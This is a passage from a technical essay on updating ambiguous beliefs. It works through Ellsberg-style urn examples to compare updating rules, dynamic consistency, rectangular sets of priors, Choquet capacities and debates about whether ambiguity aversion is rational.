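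With a threshold of 1/2, a prior has to give "not yellow" a probability of at least half of 18/20, which is 9/20. The yellow-heavy urn fails narrowly, with 8/20. If the set held just the three urns, red would now run from 1/2 to 3/4. But the averages are in the set too, and some of them pass. The average that puts 1/10 on the balanced urn and 9/10 on the yellow-heavy one gives "not yellow" a probability of exactly

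$$\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac{18}{20}+\tfrac9{10}\cdot\tfrac8{20}=\tfrac9{20}.$$

Updating this prior on the news as in the earlier calculation changes the weights on the two urns from 1/10 and 9/10 to 1/5 and 4/5, so the probability of red is $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac3{10}$. No prior that passes gives red a lower probability, so the range is from 3/10 to 3/4. The averages affect a threshold rule but not prior-by-prior or maximum likelihood updating.

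The bottom of the range moves with the threshold, while the top stays at 3/4 until the threshold rises above 8/9 and the red-heavy urn fails as well. For 100-dollar bets under the maxmin rule, the results are:

| | Range for red | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1/10 to 3/5 | 10 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Prior-by-prior | 1/4 to 3/4 | 25 dollars | 25 dollars |
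| Threshold 1/2 | 3/10 to 3/4 | 30 dollars | 25 dollars |
| Threshold 13/18 | 11/26 to 3/4 | 42.31 dollars | 25 dollars |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/2 | 50 dollars | 50 dollars |

Both extreme rules leave the bettor indifferent between red and blue, but the intermediate thresholds favour red. Kovach defends choosing red as a reasonable inference because blue does well against red mainly in the yellow-heavy urn, and "not yellow" is evidence against that urn. However, the bettor preferred blue before the news, so choosing red reverses that preference.

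Two conditions on choices characterise Kovach's rule within the maxmin theory. First, if a bettor would agree in advance to take a bet instead of a sure amount should the answer be "not yellow", the bettor must still be willing to do so after hearing that answer. In this urn, the bettor would agree in advance to take the bet on red instead of 25 dollars, and after the news, with a threshold of 1/2, the bet is worth 30. The converse can fail, because the bettor accepts the bet instead of 30 dollars after the news but would not have agreed to do so beforehand. Second, a bettor who keeps one prior must also keep every prior that made the news at least as likely.

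The threshold can depend on the event. A bettor might set it high after an answer from a trusted informant and low after one from an unreliable source, and so appear to use maximum likelihood in one case and prior-by-prior updating in the other. A fixed threshold can produce a similar difference. Suppose the answer in Kovach's urn is "not red", and the threshold is again 1/2. This answer has probability 18/20 in the yellow-heavy urn, 11/20 in the balanced urn and 8/20 in the red-heavy urn, so the red-heavy urn fails. But the probability of blue, given "not red", is lowest in the yellow-heavy urn, at 1/3, and highest in the balanced urn, at 9/11. Both of those urns pass, so the range is the same as under prior-by-prior updating. With the same threshold, the bettor's probabilities therefore show an inference about the urn after "not yellow" but not after "not red".

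This limits what an observer can learn about a bettor's threshold. In Kovach's urn, any threshold up to 4/9 keeps every prior after "not yellow", so the observer can't use the bettor's choices to tell 4/9 from 0. In the original three-colour urn, every threshold from 0 to 1 keeps every prior after "not red", because all the priors give "not red" the same probability.

A bettor who discards priors can also end up with different beliefs depending on the order of the answers. Kovach has a four-state example that translates into an urn of eight balls. The urn is either even, with two balls each of red, blue, yellow and green, or uneven, with two red, one blue, four yellow and one green. A bettor who uses maximum likelihood and is told "not green" settles on the uneven urn, which gives this a probability of 7/8 instead of 6/8. If the bettor is then told that the ball isn't yellow either, they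 put red at 2/3, since the uneven urn has two red balls and one blue. But a bettor who learns straight away that the ball is red or blue picks the even urn, which gives this a probability of 4/8 instead of 3/8, and puts red at 1/2. Both bettors have the same information, but the first had already discarded the even urn and couldn't bring it back.

Equal weights on the two urns avoid the problem and give red a probability of 4/7 in either order. Prior-by-prior updating also avoids it, because it never discards a prior that is still possible. *The Price of Relearning* distinguishes prior-by-prior updating from a method in which a person keeps one weighting of the possible models, updates it by Bayes' rule and constructs a new set from the result each time. In the eight-ball urn, the new set would not depend on the order of the answers either, as long as the person always constructed it the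 same way.

### Shrinking the set instead

Xiaoyu Cheng's *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* has a different route between the extremes. Let $C^*(E)$ be the priors that made $E$ most probable. The bettor replaces the set $C$ by

$$C_\alpha(E)=\{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q:\;P\in C^*(E),\;Q\in C\}$$

and applies Bayes' rule to everything in it. Here $\alpha=0$ gives prior-by-prior updating and $\alpha=1$ gives maximum likelihood. Cheng lets $\alpha$ vary with the event, as Kovach does with his threshold.

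In Kovach's urn, the balanced urn is the only prior in $C^*$ after "not yellow". With $\alpha=1/2$, the other two urns move halfway towards it. The red-heavy urn becomes 10.5 red, 6.5 blue and 3 yellow balls out of 20, and the yellow-heavy urn becomes 5.5, 7.5 and 7. The probability of red then runs from 5.5/13, about 0.42, to 10.5/17, about 0.62. A threshold of 13/18 gives the same lower end, but the upper end stays at 0.75. Lowering the upper end to 0.62 requires a threshold of 17/18, which raises the lower end to 0.49. So no threshold reproduces Cheng's range.

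Kovach objects that Cheng's rule can drop a prior that predicted the news well and keep one that predicted it badly. Here it drops the red-heavy urn, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 16/20, and keeps the midpoint of the balanced and yellow-heavy urns, which gave it only 13/20. Cheng regards this as a feature, because the rule uses likelihood only to decide how far to shrink the set and then preserves the set's shape. That might suit someone who takes the original set very seriously. If the purpose is to learn from the news, Kovach's objection seems stronger, since it is hard to see why preserving the set's shape should justify keeping a prior that predicted the news worse.

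Neither rule has any effect when every prior gives the news the same probability, and Cheng uses this in an example about persuasion, adapted from work by Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li. A state is high or low with equal probability. A sender wants the receiver to act as if it were high, and sends messages through one of two random devices, but the receiver doesn't know which. Under one device, a certain message has probability $\lambda/3$ and means that the state is definitely low. Under the other, the same message has probability $(1-\lambda)/2$ and leaves a 1/4 chance that the state is high. Another message works the same way with the devices swapped. The receiver avoids the action that the sender likes least only while they take that 1/4 chance seriously.

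If the receiver updates prior by prior, the sender does best by moving $\lambda$ towards 1, which raises the sender's expected payoff towards 2/3. Without ambiguity, the sender could get at most 1/2. But with $\lambda$ near 1, the message almost always comes from the device under which it means "definitely low". A receiver who shrinks the set even slightly towards maximum likelihood no longer considers 1/4 possible, so the scheme fails. The sender can fix this by setting $\lambda$ to 3/5, which gives the message a probability of 1/5 under both devices. The receiver then learns nothing about which device produced it, and the sender still gets 0.6 whatever $\alpha$ the receiver uses.

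### Letting the stakes decide

Thresholds and shrinkage both leave open how much to infer. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) suggests that this should depend on the decision the bettor will use the belief for. In Hill's theory, a person has a nested family of sets of priors. Larger sets represent vaguer beliefs held with more confidence, and more important decisions call for larger sets.

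On learning $E$, the person discards from each set in the family the priors that gave $E$ too low a probability. The cut-off is lower for the larger sets, because a high-confidence conclusion requires more evidence. Applying every possible cut-off to a single set of priors also produces a family of sets. The largest is the set given by prior-by-prior updating, the smallest is the one given by maximum likelihood updating, and Kovach's sets lie in between.

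In the three-colour urn, after "not yellow", blue becomes the better bet only once the bettor has discarded all the urns with 15 blue balls or fewer. A bettor who follows Hill's rule could therefore bet on blue when a dollar is at stake and on red when a house is. Hill knew of no experiments that had tested predictions about stakes.

The theory also allows news to make a person less certain. Suppose a bettor has a weak hunch that the urn holds no blue balls, but is confident only that it holds between 0 and 60. The hunch gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. A bettor who learned that the ball is not yellow and updated the hunch by Bayes' rule would be sure that the ball is red. But if the cut-off for weakly held beliefs is 1/2, Hill's rule drops the hunch, and the bettor uses the larger set instead. If the cut-off for that set is 1/4, all 61 urns remain possible, and the probability of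 red can be anything from 1/3 to 1.

Hill's main example is a new drug. An investor who knows nothing about it treats every cure rate from 0 to 100 percent as possible, and then sees 75 of 100 patients recover. Under prior-by-prior updating, every cure rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent remains possible, for the same reason that the 59 urns survived a thousand draws. Maximum likelihood keeps only 75 percent, and would do the same after three recoveries in four patients. A threshold gives more sensible results. If the investor keeps the cure rates that make the results at least half as likely as the best-fitting rate does, the range is about 46 to 94 percent after three recoveries in four, and about 70 to 80 percent after 75 in 100. But the threshold of one half is arbitrary, and Hill's theory only replaces that choice with the choice of a schedule that matches cut-offs to levels of confidence.

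### Re-choosing a best guess

The rules so far describe bettors who judge a bet by its worst case. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) instead describes a bettor who chooses between bets using only a benchmark prior, which is a best guess. The bettor also has a set of plausible priors that can't be ruled out, but these affect choice only when news arrives. The plausible prior that made the news most probable then becomes the new benchmark. If several tie, the bettor picks the one closest to the old benchmark, using a standard measure of the distance between distributions called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bettor then updates the new benchmark by Bayes' rule.

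Suleymanov's version of the Ellsberg urn has green balls instead of yellow. The benchmark gives each colour probability 1/3, so before the news the bettor is indifferent between betting on red, blue and green. After learning that the ball is not green, the bettor adopts the plausible prior with no green balls. The posterior is then 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, so the bettor prefers blue to red.

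Suleymanov gives an argument on each side. The two bets pay the same if the ball is green, so learning that it isn't gives no reason to stop being indifferent. On the other hand, the news suggests that the urn has more blue balls than green, and therefore more blue than red. The reweighting calculation shows that this second argument is a good reason to bet on blue in the next draw, but not on the ball already drawn. After the news, a bettor who started with equal weights on the 61 urns expects 35 blue balls and 30 red, but still finds red and blue equally likely for the drawn ball. Suleymanov's aim, though, is to describe people who depart from Bayes' rule, and people may well apply the second argument to the drawn ball.

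In a second version, the bettor knows that the urn has at least 20 blue and 10 green balls, and the benchmark is 30 red, 40 blue and 20 green. After "not green", the most favourable urn has 50 blue balls, so red gets 30/80 = 3/8 and blue 5/8, whereas Bayes' rule applied to the original benchmark would give 3/7 and 4/7. After "not blue", the bettor moves to the urn with 40 green balls and puts red at 3/7 instead of 3/5. All the plausible priors make "not red" equally likely, so after that news the bettor chooses the one closest to the old benchmark, which is the benchmark itself, and gets the Bayesian answer of 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for green. Suleymanov explains that an unambiguous event doesn't distinguish between the plausible priors, so the bettor has no reason to abandon the benchmark.

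Suleymanov proposes, without working it out in full, that the bettor could keep every plausible prior that passes a likelihood threshold. In the first version of the urn, "not green" had a probability of 2/3 under the benchmark and 1 under the best prior. With any threshold up to 2/3, the bettor would keep the benchmark and stay indifferent between red and blue. Only people with a threshold above 2/3 would then depart from Bayes' rule.

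### Heyen's two urns

Heyen argues that inference from likelihoods can turn an ambiguity-averse bettor into one who seeks ambiguity. In the example, two urns each hold one black ball, one white ball and a third that could be either colour. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the risky urn, but nobody knows how it was decided in the ambiguous urn. The bettor can win a dollar by drawing black.

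In the risky urn, the two make-ups have equal weight, so the bet is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. For the ambiguous urn, the bettor allows any weight $w$ from 0 to 1 on the make-up with two black balls. In the worst case, $w=0$, the bet is worth 1/3, so the bettor prefers the risky urn, as ambiguity-averse people usually do.

Now someone draws a ball from each urn, shows that both are black and puts them back. In the risky urn, black was twice as likely if there were two black balls, so the weight on that make-up rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the bet is worth 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, Heyen's bettor uses a threshold of 4/5. A weight of $w$ gave the black ball a probability of $(1+w)/3$, which is at most 2/3, so the bettor keeps the weights for which

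$$\frac{1+w}{3}\ge\frac45\cdot\frac23,$$

or $w\ge3/5$. Bayes' rule turns $w$ into $2w/(1+w)$, and the surviving weights now run from 3/4 to 1. In the worst case, the bet is worth $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac7{12}$, which is more than 5/9. The bettor has switched to the ambiguous urn, though the draws from the two urns were identical.

The switch comes from the extreme weights in the set. A less cautious bettor, who starts with weights from 1/4 to 3/4 on the make-up with two black balls, values the bet on the ambiguous urn at 5/12 before the draw, more than the cautious bettor's 1/3. After the draw, with the same threshold of 4/5, the weights run from 4/7 to 6/7 and the bet is worth 11/21, less than the cautious bettor's 7/12. The cautious bettor's set included a weight of 1 on two black balls. That weight makes a black draw most likely, so the others were judged against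 it. The less cautious bettor's set had no such weight. A set that starts inside another may therefore not stay inside it after the news, whereas under prior-by-prior updating it always does.

Any threshold below 3/4 solves the problem in this example, but Heyen concludes that no threshold is safe. He proves that for every threshold above 0, there is a larger urn and a run of black draws after which the cautious bettor rejects every weighting that the less cautious one keeps.

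That conclusion seems too strong for simple bets on the next ball. Take an urn with one black ball, one white ball and ten unknown ones, and a bettor who starts with every possible weighting of the 11 make-ups and uses a threshold of 1/10. After 25 black draws in a row, this bettor rejects the equal weighting. But a dollar bet on another black ball is worth about 84 cents under the worst surviving weighting and about 91 cents under equal weights, so this bettor is still more cautious than one who uses equal weights. Heyen's proof shows that the sets stop overlapping, which allows a reversal on some bet, but it doesn't show that the original reversal happens at every threshold.

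Heyen prefers prior-by-prior updating, with a set that excludes certainty about the urn. A bettor who starts with weights from 1/4 to 3/4 and keeps them all has weights from 2/5 to 6/7 after one black draw. The bet on the ambiguous urn is then worth 7/15, still less than the 5/9 for the risky one. With repeated draws, both ends of the range move towards the truth, so this bettor learns without discarding any weights. But excluding certainty is a judgement about weights. The description of the ambiguous urn gives no more reason to choose a range from 1/4 to 3/4 than one from 1/100 to 99/100, and a bettor who starts with the wider range will take longer to learn.

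## Bets planned before the news

The bettor in Kovach's urn preferred blue before hearing "not yellow" and red afterwards. A bettor whose preferences reverse like this may decide now what to do after each possible answer and then not want to do it when the answer comes. This never happens with a single prior and Bayes' rule. Someone with the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn can avoid it only by letting payoffs that are no longer possible influence the choice.

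### Ellsberg's bets with a question in the middle

Someone draws a ball from the urn with 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, and truthfully tells the bettor whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor picks red or blue and wins 100 dollars if the ball has that colour. If it is yellow, the bettor makes no choice and receives nothing in one version of the game and 100 dollars in the other.

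Before the draw, the bettor can plan to pick red or plan to pick blue. Over the two versions this makes four plans, and they are Ellsberg's four bets:

| Plan | Red ball pays | Blue ball pays | Yellow ball pays | Maxmin value before the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red, yellow pays nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.33 dollars |
| Pick blue, yellow pays nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick red, yellow pays 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.33 dollars |
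| Pick blue, yellow pays 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.67 dollars |

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, observe that waiting to learn whether the ball is yellow gives the bettor no new options. If it is yellow, picking red and picking blue pay the same, so the choice matters only if it isn't. Someone with the usual preferences should therefore plan to pick red when yellow pays nothing and blue when yellow pays 100 dollars.

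If the answer is "not yellow", the two versions of the game become identical, since in both the bettor chooses between winning 100 dollars on red and winning 100 dollars on blue. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both versions, but dynamic consistency requires red in one and blue in the other, so the bettor must violate at least one of the two principles. The argument doesn't rely on sets of priors, the maxmin rule or any method of updating, so it applies to everyone with Ellsberg's preferences.

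The updating rules differ only in which plan they lead the bettor to abandon. Under prior-by-prior updating and the ratio rule, red is the better bet after "not yellow", so the bettor abandons the plan to pick blue when yellow pays 100 dollars. Under maximum likelihood updating, blue is the better bet, so the bettor abandons the plan to pick red when yellow pays nothing.

These reversals can be expensive. In the version where yellow pays 100 dollars, a bettor who updates prior by prior picks blue if nobody answers the question, and so holds a bet worth 66.67 dollars. If the answer comes before the choice, the same bettor will pick red, which amounts to a bet on red or yellow worth 33.33 dollars. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to 33.33 dollars to choose before hearing the answer, whereas someone with a single prior would never pay to avoid free information.

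None of this happens when the question is "Is it red?". Every possible urn has 30 red balls, so a bet that pays $x$ on red is worth $x/3$ plus two thirds of its value after "not red". If two bets pay the same $x$, whichever is better before the news is also better after it. In the urn with at least 15 balls of each unknown colour, for example, a 100-dollar bet on blue is worth 25 dollars after "not red", so the bettor prefers it to a sure 20 dollars. Before the news, the two are worth $x/3+16.67$ and $x/3+13.33$, so the bet on blue is better for every $x$. Ellsberg's pairs of bets pay different amounts on a red ball, so dynamic consistency doesn't restrict how the bettor ranks them after "not red".

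### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified in 2003 what makes a set of priors safe for planning. Suppose the possible answers to a question are the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$. The set $C$ is rectangular for that question if the bettor can take the probabilities of the answers from any prior $Q$ in the set, take the probabilities inside each answer from any other priors $R_1,\dots,R_n$ in the set, and find that the combination

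$$P(A)=\sum_i Q(E_i)\,R_i(A\mid E_i)$$

is in the set too. The worst case for a plan then breaks up into a separate worst case for each answer:

$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P(f)=\min_{Q\in C}\sum_i Q(E_i)\,\min_{R\in C}\mathbb{E}_R(f\mid E_i).$$

If a bettor replaces the part of a plan that applies after one answer with something better given that answer, the whole plan never gets worse. So a maxmin bettor who updates prior by prior has no reason to abandon a plan.

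The three-colour set is already rectangular for "Is it red?". It isn't rectangular for "Is it yellow?", because the number of blue balls determines both the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red after that answer. Each ranges from 1/3 to 1, but in any one urn they multiply to exactly 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the bettor has to allow every combination, and the probability of red then runs from

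$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac19\quad\text{to}\quad1\cdot1=1.$$

The urns range from one with 10 red, 20 blue and 60 yellow balls to one with 90 red balls, although the bettor was certain that there were 30 red balls.

With this enlargement, the bettor keeps to the plans after the news, but the plans no longer match Ellsberg's preferences. A bet on red is now worth 11.11 dollars and a bet on blue is still worth nothing. Red-or-yellow is still worth 33.33 dollars, but blue-or-yellow, a bet on 60 of the 90 balls, falls from 66.67 dollars to nothing, because the enlarged set allows for an urn with only red balls. The bettor therefore prefers red to blue and red-or-yellow to blue-or-yellow, both before and after the news.

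A bettor who knows that the urn holds at least 15 balls of each unknown colour also picks red both times. In the enlarged set, the probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9. With that set, blue-or-yellow is worth 44.44 dollars and red-or-yellow is worth 50.

The enlarged set also works for only one question. Suppose a bettor has adopted it for the original urn but hears the answer to "Is it red?" instead. One bet pays 100 dollars on red or blue, and another pays 100 on red and 20 on anything else. Before the news, the bettor values the first at 33.33 dollars and the second at 28.89, and so prefers the first. After "not red", the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 20, so the preference reverses. With the original set, the bettor would have preferred the second bet all along. A bettor who doesn't know which question is coming therefore has to enlarge the set again. Gul and Pesendorfer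 (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, object that a theory restricted to suitable questions can't be used to analyse people who choose what to find out.

Their theory allows any question but lets the value of a bet depend on whether the bettor will hear the answer before the ball is shown. One of their examples has the same structure as the three-colour urn. Before updating, the bettor splits the 2/3 probability that the ball is blue or yellow evenly between the answers "yellow" and "not yellow", so after "not yellow" red and blue each get 1/2. Working backwards, the bettor values red and blue at 16.67 dollars each, and red-or-yellow and blue-or-yellow at 50 dollars each. No plan is reversed, since the bettor is indifferent within each pair both before and after the answer. But a bet on red, which has 30 winning balls whatever the mix of blue and yellow,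 is worth 33.33 dollars if the ball is simply shown and half that if the bettor first hears whether it is yellow.

### Beliefs that the bettor never held

Statisticians who use a set of priors face the same choice. They can fix a decision rule before seeing the data, judging each rule by its worst case over the whole set, or they can wait for the data, update every prior and then choose the action with the best worst case. Lim (2026) proves in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that waiting is equivalent to fixing the rule beforehand with an enlarged, rectangular set of priors. The enlarged set may contain beliefs about the quantity of interest that the statistician had excluded.

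In Lim's example, a policy either raised or lowered some outcome by 2 in the population that researchers studied, with equal probability. In the population that the decision maker cares about, the effect can differ from the study effect by up to 1, but the decision maker believes that these differences cancel on average. So if the expected effect in that population is $t$ when the study effect is positive, it must be $-t$ when the study effect is negative, for some $t$ between 1 and 3.

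A plan to approve the policy whatever the data show has an expected effect of 0 for every $t$. If the data reveal for certain whether the study effect was positive, the worst case after a positive result is $t=1$, with an effect of 1, and the worst case after a negative result is $t=3$, with an effect of $-3$. These average to $-1$, so the plan now looks worse than never approving, because the decision maker has used two different values of $t$, which no single prior allows.

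Both pieces of data had a known probability of one half, so knowing the chance of the news isn't enough to protect a plan. Lim's theorem gives a condition that is enough. If every prior gives the data the same probabilities, updating brings in no outside beliefs exactly when the set of priors is a weighted average of separate sets. Each set covers only cases that the data can never tell apart, and the choice from one set doesn't limit the choice from another. Lim calls this partially identified ambiguity, and recommends waiting for the data only when it holds.

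In the three-colour urn, the question "Is it red?" meets the condition. The set contains every prior that gives red probability 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The theorem does not cover "Is it yellow?", because yellow has different probabilities under different priors in the set. A bettor who enlarges the set for that question also admits beliefs that the original description excluded, such as an urn with ten red balls.

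### Nehring's unambiguous events

Dominiak and Lefort ask what planning requires of a Choquet bettor, who works from a capacity and need not have a set of priors. Such a bettor gives each colour a weight that depends on where its payoff ranks. The weight is the capacity of that colour together with all the colours that pay more, minus the capacity of the colours that pay more. In the three-colour urn, red gets 1/3 wherever it ranks. Yellow gets 0 if it pays the most or if only red pays more, and 2/3 if it pays the least or if only blue pays more.

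In 1999 Klaus Nehring proposed calling an event unambiguous if its total weight is the same in every ranking. This is equivalent to the condition $\nu(B)=\nu(B\cap E)+\nu(B\cap E^c)$ for every event $B$, which earlier described the events on which the updating rules agree. It is also equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle holding for $E$ and for its complement. For a convex capacity one only has to check that $\nu(E)+\nu(E^c)=1$. "Not red" passes, since $\tfrac23+\tfrac13=1$, and "not yellow" fails, since $\tfrac13+0$ is well short of 1. (Jiankang Zhang later proposed a weaker definition, which matters for the four-colour urn.)

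Dominiak and Lefort proved that a Choquet bettor who satisfies consequentialism keeps every plan if and only if the bettor updates by the ratio rule and can learn only events that are unambiguous in Nehring's sense. An earlier result by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey covered only convex capacities and assumed the ratio rule.

It is enough for $E$ to be unambiguous, because the value of any bet is then the sum of a part from inside $E$ and a part from outside it. Two bets that agree outside $E$ have the same outside part, so only their inside parts determine which is better. The ratio rule divides the inside part by $\nu(E)$, which doesn't change the ranking.

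The claim that only unambiguous events will do is too strong, and another urn shows why.

### The blue-or-green urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are blue or green, thirty are red or yellow, and the remaining thirty can be any of the four colours. The bettor knows nothing else, and will learn whether the drawn ball is blue or green.

The number of blue or green balls can be anything from 30 to 60, so the probability of "blue or green" ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. The same is true of "red or yellow". The two lower probabilities add up to 2/3, so neither event is unambiguous in Nehring's sense.

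Now suppose the answer is "blue or green". Under prior-by-prior updating, the probability of blue can range from 0 to 1, because the blue or green balls may all be green or all be blue. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the urns with 60 blue or green balls, but those balls can still be all green or all blue. The ratio rule divides 0 by 1/3 for each colour. So all three rules give blue and green a lower probability of 0 each, even though the priors give the answer probabilities as different as 1/3 and 2/3. A bet is then worth the smaller of its payoffs on those two colours.

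Plans survive as well. Let $s$ be a bet's smaller payoff on blue and green, and $t$ its smaller payoff on red and yellow. In the worst urn, the first thirty balls all pay $s$, the next thirty all pay $t$, and the last thirty pay whichever is less, so the bet's value before the news is

$$\frac{s+t+\min(s,t)}{3}.$$

Two bets that pay the same on red and yellow have the same $t$. Raising $s$ always raises the value, so the bet with the larger $s$ is better and remains better after the answer. The same holds when the answer is "red or yellow".

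This bettor has a convex capacity, satisfies consequentialism, updates by the ratio rule and never abandons a plan, but the events the bettor learns are ambiguous in Nehring's sense. The urn is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

The gap is in one step of the proof. Dominiak and Lefort take a bet $f$ and find the sure amount $x$ that the bettor considers just as good after learning $E$. They then let everything outside $E$ pay $y$, and compare a $y$ slightly below $x$ with a $y$ slightly above it. If $x$ isn't one of $f$'s payoffs, the ranking of the colours is the same in both cases, so the weights are the same too, which forces $\nu(E)+\nu(E^c)=1$. They assume "without loss of generality" that $x$ is not one of those payoffs.

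In the blue-or-green urn, a bet that pays 20 dollars on blue and 100 on green is worth 20 after the news "blue or green". If red and yellow pay 19 dollars, those colors rank last, and the weight on "blue or green" is 1/3. If they pay 21, they rank above blue, and the weight rises to 2/3. Dominiak and Lefort published the article in *Economic Theory* in 2011, with the same "if and only if" in its abstract. Dominiak's 2010 thesis, *Decision Making under Ambiguity*, has a chapter drawn from that article and repeats both the theorem and the assumption.

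For convex capacities the repair is small. The argument holds if even one bet inside $E$ has a value after the news that isn't one of its payoffs, so the exception covers only events inside which the bettor is completely ignorant. One fact about the mix of colours is enough to end that ignorance. Suppose the bettor learns that at least ten of the first thirty balls are blue. Compare a bet that pays 100 dollars on blue and nothing on green with one that pays 25 dollars on either. If red and yellow pay nothing, the bets are worth 11.11 and 8.33 dollars, and the bettor plans to take the bet on blue. If red and yellow pay 100 dollars, the bets are worth 44.44 and 50 dollars, and the bettor plans to take the 25 dollars. Once the ball is known to be blue or green, the two situations are identical, so the conflict returns and no updating rule that satisfies consequentialism can remove it.

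Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem gets these cases right. They work with capacities made up of lumps of probability, like the lump of 2/3 on "blue or yellow" in the three-colour urn. They require each possible answer either to be unambiguous or to be wholly contained in every lump that overlaps it. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every bet's value before the news equals the value the bettor gets by working backwards from the possible answers. The result holds for prior-by-prior updating, the Dempster–Shafer rule and their own rule.

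The blue-or-green urn has three lumps of probability, each 1/3, on "blue or green", on "red or yellow" and on all four colours. Each lump includes both blue and green or neither. In the three-colour urn, a lump of 1/3 includes red but not the other colour in "not yellow". Gul and Pesendorfer call ambiguity that passes their test "the most trivial form". It is trivial in that the bettor has no information about the relative likelihood of the outcomes within the event, but the event's own probability can still be very uncertain.

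### Letting the plan choose the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff's update rules allow Ellsberg's preferences and keep the bettor's original plan optimal after any event that has positive probability under every prior. The bettor applies Bayes' rule to priors from the original set, but which priors are kept depends on the options that were available and the plan the bettor chose.

In the original three-colour urn, suppose yellow pays nothing and the bettor planned to pick red. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the bettor keeps only urns with at most 30 blue balls, though not necessarily all of them, so red is worth at least 50 dollars. If instead yellow pays 100 dollars and the plan was to pick blue, the bettor keeps only urns with at least 30 blue balls, and blue is worth at least 50 dollars. The dividing line is 30 because the bettor could toss a fair coin to choose between red and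 blue. Once yellow is ruled out, that is worth 50 dollars in every urn, so the planned colour has to be worth at least as much.

It may look as if the bettor could use one belief for both versions, by keeping only the urn with exactly 30 blue balls and being indifferent. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding one more option. In their example, with the colours changed to match, the urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are red and between 30 and 50 are blue. After "not yellow", the bettor may pick red, pick blue or take a hedge that pays 52.78 dollars on either colour. Before the news the values are:

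| | Pick red | Pick blue | Take the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays nothing | 33.33 | 25.00 | 30.79 |
| Yellow pays 100 dollars | 58.33 | 66.67 | 64.58 |

The plans are the same as without the hedge. But to keep to them, the bettor now needs red to be worth at least 52.78 dollars after the news when yellow pays nothing, and blue to be worth at least that much when yellow pays 100 dollars. The first requires keeping only urns with at most 35 blue balls and the second only urns with at least 45, so no urn can be kept in both cases.

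This is hard to accept as a description of what the bettor believes about the urn. The bettor draws incompatible conclusions about its contents from the same ball and the same answer, and the only difference is a payoff the bettor can no longer receive. Keeping whichever priors justify the plan makes more sense as a way of choosing bets.

Hanany and Klibanoff defend updating in this way in their 2008 paper because it gives the best results as judged before the news, so anyone who had to adopt an updating rule in advance would want one of this kind. They also extend the approach well beyond the maxmin rule. In one application, a bettor puts equal weight on two urns of 90 balls, one with 20 blue balls and the other with 40, and dislikes bets whose expected payoff differs between the two. After the news "not yellow", Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the urn with 20 blue balls from 0.5 to 0.417,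 whatever the bettor had planned. In an example with a moderate dislike of such differences, their "smooth rule" lowers it to 0.459 if the plan was to bet on red and to 0.376 if it was to bet on blue or yellow. These adjustments are much less drastic than throwing out half the urns, but they are enough to keep the bettor to each plan.

### Are these preferences irrational?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational commits a theorist to accepting plainly irrational behaviour, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Both occur with the three-colour urn. A bettor who follows consequentialism may pay 33.33 dollars not to hear whether the ball is yellow. A bettor who sticks to the plan avoids this but is sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose this bettor has bought a separate ticket that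 pays 100 dollars on yellow. After the news "not yellow", the ticket is worthless, yet the bettor picks blue because of it and would otherwise have picked red.

The paper became the centrepiece of a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. In *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*, the editors, Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues (2009), describe the underlying question as whether the models of ambiguity aversion capture any consistent notion of rationality.

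The charge describes the bettor's behaviour correctly, because the conflict between the two principles leaves no third possibility. Whether the bettor is irrational depends on how bad each kind of behaviour is. Paying to avoid information looks worse, since it costs money. Sticking to the plan loses nothing by the bettor's own earlier standards, and the lost ticket isn't quite like an ordinary sunk cost. While yellow was possible, the ticket and the bet on blue together gave a known 2/3 chance of winning, though neither had a known chance alone. But that reason for picking blue disappears once yellow is ruled out, and people seem to feel this. In an experiment that Dominiak reports, far more of them followed consequentialism than kept to their plans.

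Siniscalchi (2011) accepts that plans can fail and models how a sensible person would deal with that. As Gul and Pesendorfer describe the model, the bettor updates prior by prior, chooses by the worst case at every stage, and takes their own later choices as given. When yellow pays 100 dollars, this bettor knows that they will pick red after "not yellow", so they don't count on the 66.67 dollars that the plan to pick blue would have been worth. They would still pay to commit to blue. They are also still averse to information, but now as a precaution against their own later choice.

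Nehring (2009), a critic from inside the field, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. But he argues that if ambiguity aversion is rational, trouble with planning may simply come with ambiguity, and theorists may have to accept it. He objects instead that dropping the sure-thing principle permits Ellsberg's choices without explaining them. Someone who simply prefers some sources of risk to others could make the same choices.

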